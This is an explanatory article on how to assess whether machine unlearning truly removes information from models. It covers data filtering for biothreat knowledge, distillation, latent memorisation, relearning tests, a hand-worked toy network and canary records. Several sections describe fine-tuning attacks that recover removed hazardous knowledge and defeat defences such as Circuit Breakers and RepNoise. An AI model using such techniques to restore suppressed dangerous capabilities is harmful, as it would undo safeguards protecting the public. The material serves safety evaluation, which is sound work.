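For dangerous knowledge, the best control is a model that never read about the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) built such models by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. Their stricter filter used a list of blocked terms and removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered and unfiltered models all had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so they differed mainly in the content of their training data.

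The researchers then trained the models further on text about the subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing defences added after the original training. Those defences included Circuit Breakers, one of the methods that failed in the airplane experiment.

They also trained the models on general Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on biological threats stayed the same, but models with Circuit Breakers soon lost their protection. General text teaches a model very little about biological threats, so the knowledge must already have been in those models' weights, as it was when Siddiqui and colleagues restored accuracy on airplanes using only the retain set.

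The filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover, but they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much training, since someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The experiments cover one subject, one model size and multiple-choice questions.

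### Identical outputs, different recovery

Filtered models can also be used to test whether copying a retrained model's outputs is enough to remove information. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on the English text alone. To make the bilingual model forget Korean, they trained it to match the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. They then trained a randomly initialized model in the same way.

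The researchers trained all the models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model at every learning rate, although its outputs before this training had suggested almost perfect unlearning. The copy that had started from random weights learned at about the same pace as the English-only model. The two copies had nearly identical outputs but different starting weights, so the difference in their learning speed shows what the old weights contributed. A similar experiment, in which a model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

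Distillation trains one model to copy another's outputs. Developers who need unlearning won't usually have an English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues also distilled models that had been unlearned with ordinary methods. One of the three methods trained for uniform outputs on the forget set. The unlearned models relearned quickly, while their distilled copies, which behaved similarly, relearned much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A model with uniform outputs can therefore relearn either quickly or slowly.

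Distilling into a new network is expensive because the new network has to learn everything else again. To reduce the cost, the researchers tried resetting the weights only partly before distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + αβ · random weights.

Here α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the size of the random part. Resistance to relearning is scored on a scale where 0 matches unlearning alone and 1 matches filtering the data. For example, if accuracy on the forgotten task after relearning is 80% with unlearning alone, 20% with filtering and 35% with a partial reset, the reset scores (80 − 35)/(80 − 20) = 0.75. Resistance rose with α, and so did the training needed to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the method matched filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation.

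The choice of β mattered less, and setting it to zero, so that the reset only shrinks the weights, could also work. One experiment used α = 0.25 and β = 0, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. Dividing by 0.75 would undo the shrinking, so the repair training afterwards is what made the change hard to reverse.

The evidence is weaker for a realistic model. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, the model relearned the knowledge more slowly but also lost 4.88% on a test of general knowledge, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they did too little repair training, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

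### Text that returns without more exposure

A model may also appear to forget something during ordinary training and reproduce it later. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) followed passages that two language models had seen only once. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn the model's continuation into the real next 64 tokens. Some passages needed more than 50 edits at one saved version of the model and fewer than 10 at a later one, although the model hadn't trained on them again in between.

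The researchers then made 200 copies of the earlier version, adding a little random noise to every weight in each copy. For many of the passages that would later reappear, at least one copy produced text close to the original. The same procedure failed for passages that the model had not yet seen. Sampling 200 responses at each of four temperatures did not reliably recover the hidden passages, so repeated sampling can miss text that a slight change in the weights brings back.

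The comparison with unseen passages is good evidence that noise didn't produce the right text by luck. It's less certain that the model had no further exposure to the passages. One published example is an automatic reply from an Ubuntu help channel, which probably appears in many chat logs with small variations. The researchers excluded passages only if another training example shared at least 30 tokens in a row with them, so reworded copies could have remained.

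A single failed attempt to reproduce a passage is poor evidence that the model has forgotten it. Duan and colleagues found that the hidden passages had a much lower cross-entropy loss than passages the model had not memorised, even when the model's most likely continuation was wrong. An evaluator can therefore measure the loss on the true text as an additional check, which takes little compute, before trying any further training.

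### Slow relearning without forgetting

A model may relearn slowly because something is obstructing the training. For example, enlarging the weights that feed a normalisation layer can slow relearning even though the network has lost nothing, and shrinking them can speed it up. Trying higher learning rates would expose this slowdown.

Some defences deliberately make fine-tuning harder. Deeb and Roger tested one called RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. After a wide search over training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. *DETER* (2026), which suppresses a subject during pretraining, openly aims to make the subject harder to learn later, not impossible. Whatever its cause, this difficulty may be valuable to a developer who wants to discourage misuse, but it isn't evidence that the information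 is gone.

One way to detect obstruction is to teach both models something neither has seen, such as a new list of invented birthdays. If the unlearned model learns this slowly too, its slowness on the forget set is weak evidence of forgetting.

It also helps to run the test on a model known to contain the hidden information. Deeb and Roger made one by teaching birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then unlearning some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and their relearning test brought it back to 83%. If a test can't recover information that an evaluator hid on purpose, its failure on another model is very little evidence that the information is gone.

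General damage to a model can distort a relearning test in either direction. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that unlearning had ruined. They stayed ruined during relearning, and their scores on the target material rose by at most 0.012. But a ruined version of Zephyr-7B gained 0.165 on the target material while its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55%. The extra training had partly repaired the whole model, so the gain didn't show that the targeted knowledge had returned.

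Comparing models with similar general ability reduces this problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) did this for a method that confines unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training, so that a developer can delete those weights afterwards. The treated model took about as many steps to relearn the subject as a model with matched general performance that was trained on weakly filtered data. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain its resistance to relearning.

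Models should also start from similar accuracy on the forget set. Suppose one model rises from 25% to 50% and another from 40% to 55%. The first gains more, but the second ends with higher accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore saves each model after every pass of unlearning, runs the relearning test on every saved version, and compares versions with nearly the same starting accuracy. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) instead shifts every curve to start at zero, which shows the gains clearly but hides each model's starting accuracy. All the unlearning methods in that comparison resisted relearning less well than retraining did.

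### Fast relearning from knowledge that was meant to stay

A model that keeps its general knowledge of biology will learn a removed topic in biology faster than a model that knows no biology. This faster learning doesn't mean that unlearning failed, so a good control has the same general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to preserve that knowledge in one of their filtered models. For the last stage of training, they ran a classifier on the documents that contained blocked terms and kept those it classified as harmless, so that the model was still trained on a similar amount of science.

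Overlap between the training and scoring material can also speed up recovery. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to recognise several clusters of points, then made it unlearn two groups of clusters, A and B. Relearning B alone raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. The effect was much weaker when the groups occupied separate regions than when they overlapped. When groups overlap, training on B also teaches the classifier something about A, so accuracy on A would rise somewhat even in a classifier that had never seen A. Running the same training on such a classifier would show by how much.

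### What a failed recovery covers

Qian and colleagues suggest that training on one part of a forget set restores the rest because unlearning often creates a single mechanism that suppresses all the material, and relearning any part of it switches that mechanism off. Their method unlearns the data in stages to create several such mechanisms. After staged unlearning in the toy problem, relearning B raised accuracy on A only to 30%, but relearning A still raised accuracy on B to 96%. An evaluator who retrained the classifier only on B would have thought it much more resistant to relearning than it was.

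The training material and method also affect how much information comes back and how quickly. In language models, Qian and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary text recovered more than fine-tuning on quiz questions, especially in models that recovered the least from quiz questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with similar sentence structure restored forgotten material more effectively than text on a similar topic. It also found that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, restored the material faster than updating the whole model. A test that uses only related topics and full fine-tuning could underestimate how much information remains.

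Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could also miss information that is still in the weights. If each fact were hidden in a different place, training on some facts might not reveal the others.

Recent methods have made recovery slower. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, find the parts of a language model that a hazardous capability depends on and change them in directions meant to affect other abilities as little as possible. They compared their method with others by relearning from a matched accuracy of about 40% on questions about hazardous subjects. Their models recovered more slowly in the later stages of relearning, but accuracy still rose substantially. They describe recovery as "delayed rather than prevented".

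The starting point also limits this comparison. Qwen3-8B, one of the original models, scored 62% on these four-option questions, so an unlearned version that started at 40% still had about two fifths of the original's advantage over guessing. Its later gains added to that remaining knowledge. The curves are enough to rank the methods by how long they delay recovery, but without a control that had never learned the subjects, they can't show how much of the recovery was fresh learning.

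## Carrying out an assessment, with a worked example

An evaluator should decide what would count as success before testing the unlearned model. Almost any model looks good on some of the many possible measurements, and it is easy to favour those afterwards. Expectations in this field are also unreliable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote down a prediction before each experimental run, and only 70 of the 131 held.

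### State the claim and fix the reference

A testable claim specifies the forget set, the kind of forgetting and what an attacker can do. "The model has forgotten these 500 pictures" is too vague because it specifies only the forget set. A testable version is that, after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on 400 of the pictures, at the best of six learning rates, the unlearned model recognises no more of the other 100 than a retrained model does after the same training. This is a claim of irrecoverability against someone who has the weights. If outsiders can only send queries, a claim about sampled responses may be enough.

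The claim determines the reference. For the deletion of listed records, it is a set of models retrained without them, and for a dangerous subject it is a model that never studied the subject. One reference model is too few. Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026), in *SUPREME*, compared unlearning methods across ten random seeds on photographs of celebrities. When they removed a random 0.1% of the training pictures from a ResNet-18, training with random labels left accuracy on the forget set 49 percentage points below the retrained model's on average. The standard deviation across seeds was 34 points, so a single run could have suggested almost anything. (The forget set had at most 18 pictures, which probably explains part of the spread.)

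The measurements also need testing on models whose contents are known. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on the TOFU facts to be forgotten and 30 on similar data without them, then checked how well common scores distinguished the two groups. ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording a response contains, had an AUC of 0.79. In about a fifth of pairs with one model from each group, the model trained without the facts got the higher score.

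Few evaluators can train 60 models, but they can at least run each measurement on the original model and the reference model. If the two get similar scores, the measurement can't detect the influence of this forget set, so a good score for the unlearned model isn't evidence of forgetting.

### Take the cheap measurements first

The first check is whether the model still works, because a ruined model passes most tests of forgetting. Yoon and colleagues recommend comparing its usefulness with the reference model's as well as the original's, because retraining without the forget set might also reduce usefulness.

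The next step is to take the measurements that need little computing: accuracy or sampled answers on the forget set, output entropy, the rank of the correct answer, the parameter norm compared with a control run, and weight distance. These are better at detecting failure than at confirming success, and some miss obvious failures. Andreou and colleagues tested six methods for making a ResNet-18 forget certain people entirely. The resulting models had weight distances of 31.5 to 32.3 from the retrained model, and their membership inference scores were all within 0.05 of its score. Yet one of them was 89 percentage points more accurate than the retrained model on new pictures of the people it was supposed to forget.

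The assessment can stop here if the model fails, or if it passes and the claim is only non-disclosure. Any stronger claim requires probes at every layer, with the same probes applied to the reference models.

Relearning tests come last because they take the most computing. They also change the weights, so the evaluator should run them on copies of the model. Feng and colleagues recommend setting an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test itself may supply to the model.

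The combinations of results support different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|
| Only the norm or weight distance has changed | None about forgetting |
| Performance on retained material is far below the reference | None about targeted forgetting, since general damage could explain the other results |
| The model does better on the forget set than the reference | It still has knowledge that came from the forget set |
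| The model does much worse on the forget set than the reference | It may satisfy non-disclosure, but it isn't equivalent to a retrained model |
| Outputs match, but probes score above the reference range | Non-disclosure on the tested inputs, with information left in the hidden layers |
| Outputs and probes match, but the model relearns faster | The weights still hold something useful that the probes missed |
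| Outputs and probes match, but the model relearns more slowly | Something may be obstructing training, so test it on unrelated new material |
| Everything matches | The results are consistent with retraining equivalence, and the recovery methods tried have failed |

The bilingual model that Lee and colleagues trained to copy an English-only one is a case of matching outputs with faster relearning.

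### A network small enough to check by hand

The example network has three inputs, three hidden ReLU units, three classes and no biases. It has learned three items. Item 1 sets input 1 to 1 and the other two inputs to 0, and it belongs to class 1. Items 2 and 3 follow the same pattern. The weight from each input to the hidden unit with the same number is 2, and so is the weight from each hidden unit to the class with the same number. All other weights are 0.

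Item 3 gives hidden unit 3 an activation of 2 and class 3 a logit of 2 × 2 = 4. The other logits are 0, so the right answer gets a probability of

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 2) = 54.6 / 56.6 = 0.965.

The entropy is 0.18 nats, out of a possible 1.10. Six weights of 2 give a norm of √24, or 4.90.

Suppose the task is to forget item 3. Here are four things a developer might do:

- *Halve*: change every weight of 2 to 1.
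- *Disconnect*: set the weight from hidden unit 3 to class 3 to zero.
- *Erase*: set both of item 3's weights to 0.1.
- *Erase and grow*: do the same, while the other four weights grow to 2.5.

A fifth case, *rebalancing*, starts from a different network, with weights of 8 in the first layer and 0.5 in the second. It computes the same function, because 8 × 0.5 is also 4. Rebalancing changes both layers' weights to 2.

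The relearning test is one step of gradient descent on item 3 with a learning rate of 1. All the weights can change, including those at zero, and the slope of a ReLU at zero counts as zero. The last four columns of the table are for item 3:

| Network | Norm | Distance from its start | Probability of right answer | Entropy | Hidden activation | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
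| Original | 4.90 | 0 | 0.965 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.975 |
| Halved | 2.45 | 2.45 | 0.576 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.837 |
| Disconnected | 4.47 | 2.00 | 0.333 | 1.10 | 2 | 0.965 |
| Erased | 4.00 | 2.69 | 0.336 | 1.10 | 0.1 | 0.341 |
| Erased and grown | 5.00 | 2.87 | 0.336 | 1.10 | 0.1 | 0.341 |
| Unbalanced | 13.88 | 0 | 0.965 | 0.18 | 8 | 0.999 |
| Rebalanced | 4.90 | 10.71 | 0.965 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.975 |

Halving the weights halves the norm and raises the entropy to 89% of its maximum. Both are easily measured signs of forgetting, but the network still answers all three items correctly. Multiplying its logits by 4 restores the original probabilities exactly.

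Rebalancing cuts the norm by 65% and moves the weights further than anything else in the table, but it doesn't change any outputs. The erased and grown network has a higher norm than the original, yet it has lost item 3 as thoroughly as the erased network has.

### Telling a disconnected item from an erased one

In the disconnected network, hidden unit 3 still responds to item 3 as strongly as before, and one training step is enough to reconnect it. Yet the network's output on item 3 is exactly uniform, so it scores slightly better on that measure of forgetting than the erased network.

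The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the prediction minus the correct answer, or (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). Multiplying by the activation of 2 gives (2/3, 2/3, −4/3), the gradient for the three weights leaving hidden unit 3. The step moves those weights from zero to −2/3, −2/3 and 4/3. The first layer doesn't change, because hidden unit 3 had no connection to the output before the step and the other two units are inactive. The new logits are −4/3, −4/3 and 8/3. The gap between the right answer and the others is 4 again, so the right answer's probability is 0.965.

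The probability returns to exactly its old value by coincidence. After one step, the gap equals the learning rate times the squared activation, so a learning rate of 0.25 would give a gap of 1 and a probability of 0.576. In the erased network, where the activation is 0.1, a step at the full learning rate of 1 raises the gap from 0.01 to only 0.03.

Retraining could also produce the erased network's weights for item 3. Suppose a new network starts with 0.1 in place of each 2 and trains without weight decay on items 1 and 2 alone. Neither item activates input 3 or hidden unit 3, so both of item 3's weights stay at 0.1. The retrained network would therefore also reach 0.341 after one step on item 3, and the disconnected network's 0.965 is far above that reference.

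Accuracy and entropy can't distinguish the disconnected network from the erased one. The disconnected network has a norm of 4.47 and the erased network has a norm of 4.00, but this difference disappears if the evaluator rebalances both networks first. Hidden unit 3 has no effect on the disconnected network's output, so rebalancing can shrink the unit's incoming weight almost to zero, which lowers the network's norm to 4.00.

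The size of the hidden activation does separate them, although a linear probe may not. A probe with no limit on its weights can multiply an activation of 0.1 by 10 as easily as it multiplies 2 by 0.5, so it identifies item 3 perfectly in both networks. Suppose instead that the probe predicts 1 for item 3 and 0 for the others, with a penalty of λ times its squared weight. If the activation is h, its prediction for item 3 is

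h² / (h² + λ).

With λ = 0.1, this is 0.98 for the disconnected network and 0.09 for the erased one. The evaluator should therefore fix the probe's penalty in advance.

Relearning also separates them, but only if the evaluator checks early enough. The erased network passes 0.965 on its eighth step, and after ten steps both networks are above 0.98. Relearning can also be this fast in full-sized networks. In the backdoor experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, one training step largely undid an edit to the last layer, and five steps undid an edit to a middle layer.

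### What three items cannot show

What the small network learned about items 1 and 2 doesn't help it predict item 3, so a uniform output is the right target here. This target is usually wrong for photographs because they share features, as the retrained image classifiers showed.

For the same reason, further training on items 1 and 2 could never restore item 3, even in the disconnected network. Siddiqui and colleagues restored accuracy on forgotten airplanes by training only on the retained pictures. The disconnected network would pass this as a test of forgetting, even though it still holds the information.

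Item 3 also has its own hidden unit and a third of all the non-zero weights. In a large model, one fact contributes very little to the norm and may be spread over many units that also serve other purposes, so nobody knows in advance which activation to check. Because the example has only one item to forget, the relearning test has to train on the same item it scores. A real test can avoid this.

### Using a smaller stand-in

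A developer who can't afford to retrain a large model can often test the planned unlearning method on a small one. The developer trains one small model on all the data and another without the forget set, applies the method to the first, and compares the result with the second.

*Beyond Data Filtering* did this with models of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. After unlearning with RMU, a model needed only 50 steps of further training to recover the original model's loss on biology. Models trained without the biology articles needed 325 to 350 steps. This is good evidence that RMU left much of the knowledge in place in models of this size.

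The researchers also expressed what remained as an amount of training data. They trained small models on English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and recorded how the loss on Spanish fell as the amount rose. They could then convert any model's loss into the amount of Spanish that would normally produce it. One model had been trained on 144 million tokens of Spanish that nobody had labelled for removal. After the researchers deleted the weights meant to hold the Spanish, its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, or 0.7% as many. An evaluator could use such a curve for any unlearning method, although it measures only what the outputs show.

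Results from a small model may not carry over to a large one. The paper describes its experiments as a proof of concept. The share of Spanish that leaked into the remaining weights fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but size can also make the problem worse. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that a model with 8 billion parameters memorised text after fewer repetitions than one with 1 billion. It is therefore worth testing at least two sizes to see whether the gap between the unlearned and retrained models grows or shrinks as size increases.

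### Planting records before training

Another option is to add invented records, often called canaries, to the training data and later try to make the model forget them. The developer knows what each record contained and how often it appeared. A model couldn't work out an invented password from other data, so it is easy to predict how a model that never saw the password would score.

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, used canaries to study forgetting during ordinary training. They ranked all the possible secrets by the model's loss on each and calculated

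exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one).

With 1,024 possible secrets, exposure is 10 if the true one ranks first and 1 if it ranks in the middle. In a speech-recognition model trained on 20 copies of each canary, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps after the researchers removed the canaries from the training set. This made the secrets about 330 times harder to guess. The researchers warn that attacks like this can't prove a model has forgotten.

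*Hubble* is a set of public language models built for this kind of test. Wei and colleagues planted book passages, invented biographies and test questions in the training data, and randomly assigned each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also trained matching models without any of the planted text, so anyone testing an unlearning method on these models already has a reference model.

They tried three unlearning methods on the largest planted model. The forget set was half of the records that had appeared 256 times, and the other half were supposed to stay. No method brought the forget set down to the level of the matching model while leaving the rest intact. All three also damaged the records meant to stay, which a test of general knowledge alone could easily miss.

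A canary is useful only if the model memorised it. In the same model, a simple membership inference attack on the biographies had an AUC of 0.54 for records that appeared once, 0.90 for those that appeared 16 times and 1.0 for those that appeared 64 times. With a single copy, there is almost nothing to detect even before unlearning. But a record repeated 64 times may behave differently from a customer's record that appeared once. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) concludes that it is uncertain what recovering canaries implies about other training records, and finds that several choices in canary design can change the results a lot.

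Developers of existing models can plant records only through further training. *PEBench* (2025) does this for models that handle both images and text. It fine-tunes one copy of a model on pictures of fictitious people and events, and a second copy, the reference, on the same data without the forget set. Producing the reference this way takes little compute, but Deeb and Roger's birthday experiments suggest that facts learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts learned in the original training.

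### Withholding data from training

The substitute that takes the least compute is the original model's behaviour on data it never saw. LoTUS used this behaviour to set its target, and *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* does much the same with predictions on held-out images.

The withheld examples have to resemble the forgotten ones. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) tested this with artificial examples written to be similar to the forget set. A retrained model had similar losses on these examples and on the forget set, but different losses on unrelated questions.

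The surest way to get a good match is to choose the withheld examples at random before training. *Hubble* did this by assigning some of its planted records zero copies. A company could do the same with real data by leaving out a random 1% of records from every source.

Withheld records can also serve as a control for relearning. The evaluator trains one copy of the unlearned model on forgotten records and another copy on the same number of withheld records. If the first copy learns faster, the unlearned model has probably kept some information about the forgotten records. Both copies start from the same damaged or obstructed weights, so general damage is unlikely to explain the difference.

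This comparison works for individual records but not for a whole subject, because a model trained on biology also does better on withheld biology texts. It also can't show how retraining would have changed the rest of the model. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) also avoids a reference model by testing for statistical dependence in the unlearned model's outputs. Because this test uses only outputs, it can't rule out information in the hidden layers.
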